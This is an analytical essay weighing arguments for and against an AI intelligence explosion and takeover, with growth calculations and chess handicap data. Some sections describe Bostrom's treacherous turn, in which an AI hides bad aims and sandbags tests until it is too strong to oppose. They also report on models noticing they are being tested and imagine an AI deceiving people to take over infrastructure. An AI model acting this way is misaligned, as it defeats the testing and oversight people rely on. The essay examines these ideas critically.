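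This refutes the idea that anything able to work on itself will keep getting better. It is less of a problem for Good, whose machine is supposed to think of better rules itself. Chiang also has a more general doubt about that claim. He accepts that engineers can improve a system's performance over a wide range of situations, but an intelligence explosion seems to require that such improvement have essentially no limit.

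He does think recursive self-improvement occurs, but in human civilisation as a whole, where each generation inherits tools and ideas that make the next ones easier to find. Even *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply that rejects one of his main assumptions, mostly accepts this. The view also fits the difficulty about single engineers and chip companies. On this view, a population improves itself with the help of its libraries and factories, and a machine would have to replace much of this to do the same alone.

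The comparison with Anselm fails in one respect. Good claimed that there will be an explosion if people build such a machine, but he didn't try to define the machine into existence. The section of his paper on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about 4 of some 50 pages. Much of the rest is a theory of how groups of brain cells might store meaning, which he hoped would help people build one.

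Later defenders also argue separately that the machine will arrive. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers divides the case into three premises: there will be AI at the human level; if so, there will be AI above it; and if so, there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. One of his arguments for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. He adds the condition that nothing such as a disaster or a deliberate ban gets in the way. In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Muehlhauser and Salamon likewise treat the arrival of human-level AI and a later intelligence explosion as two claims that need separate evidence.

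A post on Econlib complains that people can imagine someone clever enough to keep making himself cleverer, past all understanding, but that observing the world is a better way to learn about it than imagining. That is a fair objection to anyone who offers only this story. Chalmers, however, appeals to evolution, which did happen. His later premises are harder to support by observation, because no one has watched a machine redesign itself many times.

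### A theory of betterness

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that intelligence was a single thing a machine could improve. In his parody *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), collected in *Our Future*, someone discovers a grand theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer, sexier, better organised and better at theorising about betterness. After a few rounds he has the best army and conquers the world, so it would seem important to make sure that he was nice.

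Nobody worries about this, because "better" doesn't refer to a single property explained by a single theory. Hanson thinks much the same is true of "intelligent". An intelligent person, firm or machine has many useful capabilities, and there is generally no quick way to improve them all together. He makes an exception for removing a handicap, as when a drug wears off and nearly all of a person's capabilities improve at once. Otherwise, he thinks, useful theories for improving capabilities are rarely very general.

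In an earlier essay, Hanson made the same joke about cities. New York's land was worth trillions of dollars because of how people had organised themselves on it, so, the joke went, anyone who discovered a deep theory of cities should be able to build a vastly better city, sell the land and buy an unbeatable army. Hanson's answer was that a good city comes from getting lots of details right, and he thought the same was true of a good mind.

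Recent progress in AI weakens part of this objection. Developers now train a single model on an enormous range of text, and with more data and computing power it gets better at translation, programming, law and chemistry, though not equally. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that in early 2023 the best models did little better than guessing on hard science questions, while the best models two years later outscored experts with doctorates. A fairly general method and a great deal of money improved many capabilities together, without a grand theory of intelligence.

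But Hanson had a second argument that doesn't depend on intelligence being a jumble. In a 2008 debate, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he pointed out that people have always used tools to improve tools. Sometimes a set of tools improves quickly this way, but the burst usually runs out. By his count, no more than three such bursts in history had a large and lasting effect on the growth of the world economy.

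Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for thinking, and then to use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the first computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long lead in an important technology, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson thought that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

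Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how quickly a system's output became an input to its own further improvement, and he thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't. The distinction is plausible, because an AI that designs a better AI has replaced the designer, while a better mouse leaves an engineer with the same brain. This difference makes a long burst of improvement more likely than it was for Engelbart, but it doesn't show how long the burst would last.

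### The growth assumption

A little arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose that an AI's first redesign adds 10 points to its intelligence, on some suitable scale, and that each later redesign adds r times as much as the one before. After n redesigns the total gain is

10 + 10r + 10r² + … + 10rⁿ⁻¹.

If r is less than 1, this can never exceed 10/(1 − r), however many redesigns there are.

| r | Gain after 10 redesigns | Gain after 50 redesigns | Ceiling |
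|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.98 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | None |
| 1.1 | 159 | 11,639 | None |

In every row, each machine designs a better one, as Good supposed. In the top row, the total gain never reaches 21 points, even though the improvements continue forever. Good's definition is not enough to determine which row is right.

Chalmers assumes that whenever designers become more intelligent, they get better at designing intelligent systems by the same proportion. He calls this the "proportionality thesis". If the first machine starts at 100 points and each generation is 10 per cent better than its parent, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 points and so on, as in the bottom row.

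The outcome also depends on how long each redesign takes. With r = 1 the gains are steady, but if the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the machine completes an unlimited number of redesigns within two years. Mathematicians call growth that approaches infinity at a fixed date hyperbolic. In one of Bostrom's models with this shape, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. In practice something would interrupt this growth, but the model illustrates how much some versions of the argument assume.

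### Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks this assumption directly. He is willing to grant for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He denies that anyone has given good grounds for expecting their intelligence to go on growing at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude. He gives five reasons for doubt:

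1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Showing that such growth is physically possible, or that nobody can rule it out, isn't enough.
2. Good ideas become harder to find, as fish do in a pond once people have caught the easy ones. American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
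3. Bottlenecks hold up the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a program's work without limit but can't touch the rest, the program becomes at most ten times faster.
4. Physical limits get in the way. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten atoms across, and a factory to make them costs billions of dollars.
5. Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the quantities that engineers have been increasing. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reserves, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best steady, linear gains.

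Thorstad also warns against assuming that a growth trend will continue. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model implied an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad also criticizes the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person, saying that a fairly small difference in their ability to design things led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to invent a computer, so greater intelligence does not always mean greater design ability.

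Bostrom offers a more detailed account, in which an AI's rate of improvement equals the quality-weighted effort put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Thorstad accepts some of Bostrom's examples of easy improvement, such as that an AI trained on a small database would learn more from the whole Library of Congress. But such examples show only that progress may be fast for a while, and a defender of an intelligence explosion has to show that it stays fast.

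### The best reply

Bostrom's fraction suggests a reply to the fishing argument. Harder problems slow progress only if research effort doesn't grow to match them, and here the AI does the research. Suppose each doubling of its ability takes three times as much research as the one before. If each doubling also lets it do research four times as fast, the time per doubling falls from 12 months to 9 and then to just under 7. If each doubling only lets it do research twice as fast, the time rises from 12 months to 18 and then to 27.

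Thorstad gives the example of computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, research on chips became eighteen times less productive, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies put in more people and money. Over roughly 21 doublings, each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the last. Thorstad rightly says that human institutions can't keep increasing their effort like this, but a population of AI researchers might, if each doubling added enough to their abilities or their numbers. How much AI already speeds up AI research is therefore better evidence on whether they could than anything in Good's definition.

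His point about linear gains is weaker than it looks, because whether gains are linear depends on the scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much over a long match, and a player rated 800 points above can expect about a hundred times as much. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the ratio of scores. But if nobody has a natural unit of intelligence, a defender can't simply assert that intelligence will grow exponentially either.

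The bottleneck argument better supports the claim that growth would slow than the claim that it would stop. Thorstad makes both claims, writing first that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth and later that it would be enough to halt an explosion. A bottleneck that caps the speed-up at tenfold still allows a tenfold speed-up, and designers can sometimes replace the slow part. Similarly, nearly everyone agrees that physical limits would stop growth somewhere, but the ceiling in the table's second row might still be far above any human's ability.

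In *New report*, the 2013 announcement of his paper on the subject, Yudkowsky suggests that the growth of our ancestors' brains is a sign of increasing returns. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would have stopped enlarging them if the benefits of extra tissue hadn't outweighed the energy it used. He suspects that improvements in the brain's wiring made each addition more valuable. This is at least evidence about a real series of improvements, rather than a single pair of people. But the returns were in survival and offspring, and selection did not get better at designing brains over time.

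On balance, Thorstad is right that no one has shown that r stays at or above 1 for long. But he hasn't shown that r falls below 1 early, and even a short period with r at or above 1 could produce a machine far more intelligent than people.

Even a long intelligence explosion would not by itself produce a maximal AI. Good defined his machine by its intellectual activities, so the last machines in his series would be extraordinarily skilled at design. Thorstad asks why anyone should credit such machines with godlike powers. Good's definition doesn't cover getting their designs built, which is where most of the real-world limits apply.

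## Arguments from human ignorance

When critics ask how an AI would get its designs built or get past an army, they sometimes hear that nobody can say, because the AI would be much cleverer than anyone trying to guess.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote about AI, has a good example in favour of this reply. People in the eleventh century could have understood how running cold river water over a house's surfaces would cool it. An unexplained sketch of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to them, because they didn't know the facts that make it work. A much cleverer AI might likewise win by a method that nobody would recognise in advance.

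So failing to see how something would work is weak evidence that it won't, and no evidence that it will. A sketch of a machine that didn't work would have baffled the same people just as much. Even with a perfect sketch, no workshop of the time could have built or powered the air conditioner.

Someone can therefore use the reply to claim either that a critic hasn't ruled out the AI's success or that people should expect the AI to succeed. Ignorance can support only the first claim. Philosophers of religion have debated a very similar argument for decades, and the legal scholar John Danaher used their debate to examine the argument about AI.

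### The problem of evil

The problem of evil is the difficulty of reconciling the world's suffering with a God who has all the omnipredicates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* distinguishes two versions. In the logical version, God and evil cannot both exist. The evidential version claims only that evil makes God's existence unlikely. The philosopher William Rowe's well-known example is a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. The argument goes roughly like this:

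1. If God exists, he permits an evil only when he has to, either for the sake of a greater good or to prevent something worse.
2. After a lot of thought, nobody can find a good that required the fawn's suffering.
3. So there is probably no such good.
4. So God probably doesn't exist.

Sceptical theists deny that step 3 follows from step 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* gives the example of a doctor who drops a needle, looks it over and says it is free of germs. The doctor isn't justified in saying so, because a needle covered in germs would look the same. Failing to see something is evidence that it isn't there only if you would probably have seen it had it been there.

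Sceptical theists think God's reasons are like the germs. They think people are in much the same position with God as a baby who can't judge its parents' plans for its life. Michael Bergmann adds that people have no good reason to think the goods they know about are representative of all goods, so they shouldn't generalise from them.

Critics reply that this scepticism is hard to limit. Suppose someone walking in the woods finds a child tied to a tree, bleeding and close to death. Most people would call an ambulance, but these critics argue that a sceptical theist has to admit that the child's agony may serve a greater good, and so can't tell whether to step in. Others argue that if God may have reasons beyond human understanding, he may have such reasons for lying in scripture. Rob Lovering goes furthest, arguing that sceptical theism undermines every argument for God's existence, because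 each relies on some claim about what God would do.

### Danaher's parallel

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher (2015) draws a parallel between sceptical theism and Bostrom's 2014 book, but takes no side on whether sceptical theists can answer these objections. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, that its intelligence would not guarantee benevolent goals, and that almost any goal would give it reason to acquire resources people need.

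Testing an AI before release is an obvious safeguard, but it may not show whether the AI's aims are good. Its makers could keep it in a sealed, simulated world and release it only after it had behaved well for a long time. Bostrom argues that an AI with bad aims that understood its situation would behave well until it was too strong for human opposition to matter. He calls this the treacherous turn. Such an AI might also fail some tests deliberately to hide how capable it was.

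Danaher sees the same structure in both debates:

| | Sceptical theism | The treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| Belief under challenge | God exists | A superintelligence could destroy humanity |
| Evidence against it | Some suffering seems pointless | The AI seems benign under test |
| Conclusion blocked | The suffering probably is pointless | The AI probably is benign |
| Reason for blocking it | God may have reasons people can't grasp | The AI may have plans people can't detect |

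Danaher concedes three differences between the theists' argument and Bostrom's, but he doesn't think they destroy the parallel. First, God is supposed to be maximally intelligent and powerful, whereas a superintelligence need only be far above people. Second, God is supposed to have created everything, so everything is some evidence of his character, while an AI's testers have only its behaviour as evidence. Third, theists resist an inference from what looks evil, while Bostrom resists one from what looks good.

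He sympathizes with the concern about AI. He knows the jokes about the "rapture of the nerds" and doesn't want to add to them. He aims to "debug" Bostrom's argument, and he says legitimate worries about AI can easily survive his criticism.

### Two opposed conclusions

Danaher thinks the treacherous turn leads to one of two conclusions, and he doesn't choose between them.

One is a reductio, meaning that the idea leads to absurdity and so needs revising. If an AI can hide its intelligence, perhaps Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer, Watson, was already doing so in 2015. Engineers constantly rely on a machine's past behaviour, mostly with success. Danaher compares refusing to do so with David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume was right in a sense, but nobody can live without relying on past experience. On this view, people should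 still take AI risk seriously, but they can put more trust in careful testing.

The other conclusion is that Bostrom isn't nearly worried enough. People have little idea how a superintelligence would reason, so perhaps they ought to take outlandish possibilities seriously. In that case they should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has started to deceive them. An AI's apparent benefits would not reassure them, because a system that helps people today might still ruin them later.

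Danaher traces the dilemma to "an absurdly low modal standard" in the debate, which has given scenarios great practical importance merely because they are possible. He asks both sides to settle what the standard should be.

In a later summary of the paper for the IEET, the institute where Carrico had been a fellow, Danaher reported Kaj Sotala's objection that people knew enough about how existing systems worked to be confident that none was plotting. Danaher agreed that he had pushed his argument too far, but he still thought it would be easy to create a treacherous AI without noticing, because nobody had a good idea of what to look for.

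The comparison with Hume is the weakest part of the reductio. The sun has no reason to behave differently when astronomers are watching. A restaurant owner who knows the inspector comes on Tuesdays will have a clean kitchen that day, and someone who wonders about Wednesday isn't doubting all past experience. Their doubt has a specific cause, and an unannounced inspection can reduce it.

The doctor's needle suggests a better question, which is whether the test would have gone differently if the AI had bad aims. Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that it has them. A well-meaning AI always passes the test, and one with bad aims passes with probability p. After a pass, the chance that the AI has bad aims is

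0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9).

If p is 0.1, this comes to about 1%, so the test was very informative. If p is 0.5, it is about 5%. If p is 1, because the AI always sees through the test, it stays at 10%.

The last case counts against Danaher's more alarming conclusion, because a useless test does not change the danger. Anyone who was counting on the test to lower the 10% figure has reason to be more worried than before, but the figure itself needs other support. Similarly, sceptical theism may protect belief in God from one objection, but it gives nobody a reason to believe, and atheists can accept it too.

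### Whether models notice that they are being tested

In 2015, people could only guess at p. Researchers can now measure whether a model notices that it is being tested, which bears on p. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run.

An AI can't save its bad behaviour for real use unless it can distinguish real use from a test. Bostrom had to imagine an AI that could do this, but there is now evidence that models sometimes suspect a test when they are in one. This evidence weakens Danaher's charge that the worry rests on mere possibility. Sotala's reassurance is also weaker now, because developers understand much less about the inner workings of today's large models than programmers understood about Watson.

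But a model can notice a test without cheating on it, just as a pupil who knows she is sitting an exam may just answer the questions. A treacherous turn also requires a hidden aim, and enough patience and consistency to keep it hidden until the right moment. The rise to 20.6% isn't evidence of any of these. It also comes from a single experimental run, so it doesn't show how often other models notice tests.

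The figure is also hard to convert into a value for p. A model might notice a test without giving any sign. Another might suspect a test everywhere, even in real use, so its suspicion wouldn't help it choose when to misbehave. If we take the figure at face value, the model failed to notice the test in almost four fifths of cases, and good behaviour in those cases still gives the testers some evidence.

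Measuring an AI's awareness also can't show whether it would ever be strong enough to ignore human opposition. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI drops its pretence only once it is that strong, so the prediction of disaster needs separate support.

### Predicting the win without the moves

A defender who makes that prediction has to claim some knowledge of a mind whose reasoning people can't follow. If nobody can know anything about how a superintelligence would reason, nobody can know that it would want more resources. Complete ignorance would therefore be as much of a problem for the defender as Lovering thinks it is for theists.

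Yudkowsky answers that people can know a good deal about the outcome without knowing the steps. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found he couldn't write a story about someone far more intelligent than himself. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so its programmers had to give up predicting its moves to build something that played better than they did. But they knew it would try to win, and the stronger it got, the surer they could be that it would win.

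The entry adds a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You then assign the same probabilities to each machine's next move, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect that you missed something, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, you assume it's a blunder. Your confidence that Deep Blue will win therefore comes from what you know about Deep Blue, and your ignorance of its moves doesn't add to that confidence.

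In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives a more everyday case. A friend is driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. He says this depends on the friend wanting to get him there, planning well enough, and knowing the city. He also takes for granted a working car and open roads.

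This is a good answer to the claim that people can know nothing about a smarter mind. It also shows that "it is smarter than you" is not enough to predict success. A defender also needs evidence about the AI's goals, its skill at the particular task, and the resources it has. Sceptical theists use chess too, comparing people with a novice who can't see the point of a grandmaster's move. But the novice has good reason to trust the grandmaster, who has won many games.

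### From chess to a real economy

Chess has known rules, a fixed goal and a long record of results. Suppose instead that an AI is trying to take over a country's power stations and chip factories against their owners' will.

Nobody completely knows the laws of nature that govern this contest, and the players can break the human laws. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out that this is true even of a chess game played in the real world. A player can bribe the referee, drug the opponent or secretly switch the pieces. More options give more scope for cleverness, but the opponent also has more options, such as unplugging the computer.

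A companion entry, *rich domain*, counts a domain as rich partly because people can't easily set absolute limits on what might happen in it. This difficulty is a good reason not to promise that an AI is safely contained. But it shows only that nobody has proved escape impossible, which is a poor reason to predict that the AI will get out. When the rules aren't known, the nearest substitute is knowledge of particular steps, such as how long a power station takes to build and who has to agree to it.

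In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, Barak and Edelman doubt that skill at long-term planning would help an AI much. They argue that the real world is chaotic, so beyond a certain horizon even a brilliant planner can't predict events better than someone using simple rules of thumb. They expect AI's main advantage to be in work that people can judge on its merits, such as engineering. People using AI for such work could then compete successfully with an AI that made long-term plans.

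The critics have a point about elaborate schemes, but a planner doesn't always need to see far ahead. In Yudkowsky's example, the friend driving him to the airport can't forecast the traffic, but he turns off when he meets a jam, and they still get there. An AI that corrected its course quickly might do well in a world it couldn't predict, although its opponents would be correcting their course too.

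A bigger problem for the comparison is that everyone knows Deep Blue's goal, whereas the fear about a superintelligence is partly that nobody will know its aims. In place of a known goal, people usually argue that almost any aim requires resources. *Vingean uncertainty* supports this with the example of an alien machine full of superconducting cables. An engineer could guess that the cables were for carrying electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. That is a reasonable basis for predicting that an AI would seek resources. It is less clear whether the AI would try to seize them, since it might do better by trading or working for people, and whether it would succeed is a separate question.

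No AI has ever fought people for control of an economy, so there are also no past results to judge such a contest by. AI systems have records in narrower work, such as writing software, negotiating and running a business. These records are stronger evidence the more closely the work resembles the contest, especially if other people are actively trying to stop the AI.

Barak and Edelman cite data on Swedish men in which the chief executives of large firms scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average on the army's cognitive tests, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. This may mean that cleverness isn't the main thing that puts people in charge. But the scores cover a narrow range and many doctors don't want to run a company, so we can infer little from them about a machine far outside the human range.

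### Chess with missing pieces

Chess also gives both players equal armies, whereas a new AI would start with fewer resources than the rest of the world. Handicap games, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, provide some of the few hard numbers on how far skill makes up for a lack of resources.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, when it started with fewer pieces. He is a casual player rated about 1100 and Stockfish is rated about 3549, so the standard formula gives him about a one in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. He avoided blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could, until little was left except his extra queen. When Stockfish started without two bishops, it won about half the games. Without a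 rook, it beat him about 20 times in a row before he drew, and he needed about 30 more games to win one.

So some handicaps are too large for any amount of chess skill to overcome, even against a mediocre player, but the handicap needed can be larger than people expect. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a match in which a program trained for handicap games played without one of its rooks. Its opponents ranged from strong club players to an International Master. They had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while the program moved quickly and played up to 12 games at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. For decades, people had thought it obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer.

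The same program had done much better in faster games. With about three minutes a side, and again without a rook, it had scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against some of the world's top 50 players. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the program performs about 600 rating points better in fast games than in slow ones. If something similar holds outside chess, slow construction and slow institutions would hinder an AI both by delaying its plans and by giving its opponents time to think.

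These results rest on over a million games that the handicap programs had completed online by December 2025. But *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of the online games, suggests that the record may overstate the program's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder setting.

titotal notes that secrets, inventions and betrayals would favour the cleverer side in a real conflict. On the other hand, an AI caught early might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for its electricity. (One of his readers answered that a superintelligence wouldn't let itself be caught early.) Chess players found out how much a rook is worth against a superhuman opponent by playing thousands of games, and nobody has a comparable figure for a power station or an army.

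## The case that intelligence is only one limit among several

The returns to intelligence are how much more gets done when intelligence rises and everything else stays fixed. Handicap games measure these returns in chess. Many sceptics think the returns shrink quickly in most real work, because a cleverer chemist still has to wait for the culture to grow and a cleverer engineer still needs steel.

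### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly's blog post *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008) gives that name to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, was arguing against a scenario then popular with people who expected a singularity, a sudden leap in technology once machines outthink their makers. In it, a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and solves protein folding a few hours later. It emails orders to laboratories that make proteins, and two days later a courier delivers ingredients that assemble themselves into a machine for building better machines.

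Kelly imagined an AI of this kind arriving on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and asked what would happen the next day. His answer was "not much". Nobody can work out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about everything ever published, because the published work doesn't contain enough data. Someone has to do experiments, and living cells metabolise at their own pace, so the results take days, months or years. Kelly also claims that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

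Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult*, also posted as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that simulation can't eliminate the wait for experiments, because a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. Researchers can use a simpler model, but they then have to check it against real cells, and that check can go only as fast as the cells do.

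The claim about the collider is too strong. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson from theory in 1964, and experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider found it in 2012. So thinking did produce something new, though confirming the prediction took 48 years and an enormous machine.

Kelly also says little about how many experiments a discovery needs. Biology may fix the length of each experiment, but the number depends partly on how well researchers choose them. If each round takes six months, a team that needs twelve rounds will take six years, while a team that chooses better and needs only three will finish in eighteen months. Kelly accepts that AI would speed up discovery significantly. His argument is a good answer to the two-day scenario, but it is much weaker against the prediction that AI will fit several decades of medical progress into one.

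### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

In the 2017 essay, Kelly disputes five assumptions that he finds behind stories of an AI takeover. The two most relevant here are that intelligence can expand without limit and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He rejects the second as "thinkism", his term for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress.

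His argument against the first is that science knows of no other infinite physical quantity. Temperature and speed both have limits, so intelligence presumably has one too. He then asks why that limit shouldn't be just above human intelligence, or even at it.

There probably is a limit, as Thorstad also argued, but Kelly gives no evidence that it is close. Another sceptic, the programmer Maciej Ceglowski, gave a good reason to doubt that it is in his 2016 talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People*. Before the industrial age, someone who met a cheetah might have thought that nothing could go faster, but engineers later built motorcycles, which are faster and which evolution had no direct route to. Engineers may likewise be able to build much cleverer minds that evolution couldn't reach.

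Kelly also asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI's abilities were growing exponentially. Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so the levels arrive at a steady rate. His answer resembles Thorstad's point about linear gains and has the same weakness, since nobody knows how much difference a "level" makes.

Kelly ends by admitting that he could be wrong. He puts the chance of a singularity above zero and compares it to an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but shouldn't govern city planning.

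### Two calculations

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years: two of analysis, five of clinical trials, and three of approval and manufacture. An AI that does the analysis instantly shortens the programme to eight years, making it 1.25 times as fast. A more intelligent AI can't improve on that, because the analysis already takes no time.

More generally, if thinking takes up a fraction f of the time and AI makes the thinking s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

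1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

However large s becomes, the overall speedup stays below 1/(1 − f). In the drug programme, f is 0.2, so the limit is 1.25. In Thorstad's example of a computer program, f is 0.9, so the limit is 10. The limit therefore depends heavily on how much of a job is thinking.

The success rate matters as well as speed. Suppose that one programme in ten used to produce an approved drug, and that the AI chooses candidates so well that three in ten now do. Each programme still takes eight years, down from ten, but a company running the same number at a time gets 3 × 1.25 = 3.75 times as many approved drugs a year.

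The second calculation concerns output. Let A be the amount of AI work and K the amount of everything else a job needs, such as laboratories, materials and people's time. Suppose that output Y is the harmonic mean of the two:

Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/K).

If A and K both start at 1, output is 1. As A grows without limit, 1/A approaches 0 and output approaches 2K, so with K still at 1, unlimited AI work only doubles output. The table shows this in the column where K is 1, and also shows what happens if the other inputs grow.

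| AI work (A) | Output if K = 1 | Output if K = 2 | Output if K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.33 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.92 | 18.2 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | 20 |

The harmonic mean suits work in which neither input can easily replace the other. The calculation is the same as in the drug example, except that thinking takes up half the time instead of a fifth. Where AI work can more easily replace other inputs, the ceiling may disappear. For example, if output were the geometric mean, √(AK), a hundred times as much AI work would give ten times the output.

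Both results assume that the other inputs stay fixed. The trials still take five years in the first calculation, and K stays at 1 in the second. If the AI also helped halve the time for trials, approval and manufacture, the drug programme would take four years and run 2.5 times as fast.

The harmonic mean also shows where a capable AI would do the most good. When A is 100 and K is 1, doubling the AI work raises output by about half a per cent, whereas doubling everything else nearly doubles it. The AI's owners would therefore have a strong reason to use it to build laboratories and shorten trials. The arithmetic doesn't establish how quickly AI could expand these other inputs, so a defender and a sceptic who predicts a low ceiling both have to support their answers with other evidence.

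### Cats, emus and cooperation

Some of the other inputs are people, who can refuse. Ceglowski's example is that Stephen Hawking could have learned everything about cat behaviour and still failed to talk an unwilling cat into a carrier. He thinks the comparison is fair despite Hawking's disability, because an AI would start out on a server without a body and would have to talk people into doing what it wanted. Having a body wouldn't help much. Einstein, whom Ceglowski describes as burly, would have had to use force, and the cat could have fought back hard.

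His last example involves whole groups. In the 1930s the Australian army went after emus with machine guns to help struggling farmers. The birds scattered, and the army gave up.

These examples show that understanding a creature is not enough to control it. But the humans had the advantage of being able to try another method after the first one failed. Hawking could have asked somebody else to put the cat in the carrier, and the government later paid hunters a bounty for each emu, with about 57,000 bounties claimed in six months of 1934. An AI could likewise ask, pay or deceive one person to get round another.

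Ceglowski also suggests that an AI might be no better at thinking like a human than humans are at thinking like cats. That was a reasonable doubt in 2016, but developers have since trained AI systems on vast amounts of human writing. Humans have nothing similar to learn from about how cats think.

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker makes the broader complaint that people treat intelligence as a miracle drug that can solve any problem, and so imagine an AI with God's omniscience and omnipotence. Like Kelly, he answers that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, so running a program faster doesn't produce it. He adds that an AI seeking power would be helpless without human cooperation.

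Pinker is right about the godlike AI, but a machine can be dangerous with far less power than that. His point about cooperation was also more reassuring in 2018. Companies now give AI systems access to email, software and money, because a system that can act is more useful than one that can only answer questions. People who cooperate for this reason may not realise what they are helping with. They can still withdraw their help once they find out, so the AI's power would depend on how quickly they did and how much they relied on it.

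### AI as normal technology

The most developed version of the objection appears in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The paper describes current AI as a normal technology, predicts that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and argues that we should treat it as one. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They use it to reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species.

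Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think power is what matters for AI's effects. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but far more power, because of their tools and accumulated knowledge. So they think an AI should be compared with trained people who have tools, including AI, rather than with an unaided human brain.

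In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams with fairly simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events. They think such teams can already extract nearly all the useful information in the data when forecasting an election. This differs from chess, where a computer's ability to calculate gives it a decisive advantage. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

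These predictions are useful because experiments can refute them. If the prediction about persuasion is wrong, the error matters more for safety than for the economy, since an AI that could talk its supervisors into anything would be hard to control even if companies adopted it slowly. The comparison with people who have AI tools also assumes that the AI is on their side. In the scenarios people fear, the AI is the opponent, and people would have to resist it using older or weaker systems they still trusted.

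The other main part of the argument concerns speed. Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into invention, innovation and diffusion, and split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. The examples in the table come from a presentation by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | A typical source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
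| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Making a capability useful and reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | Learning new skills and habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changing organisations and laws |

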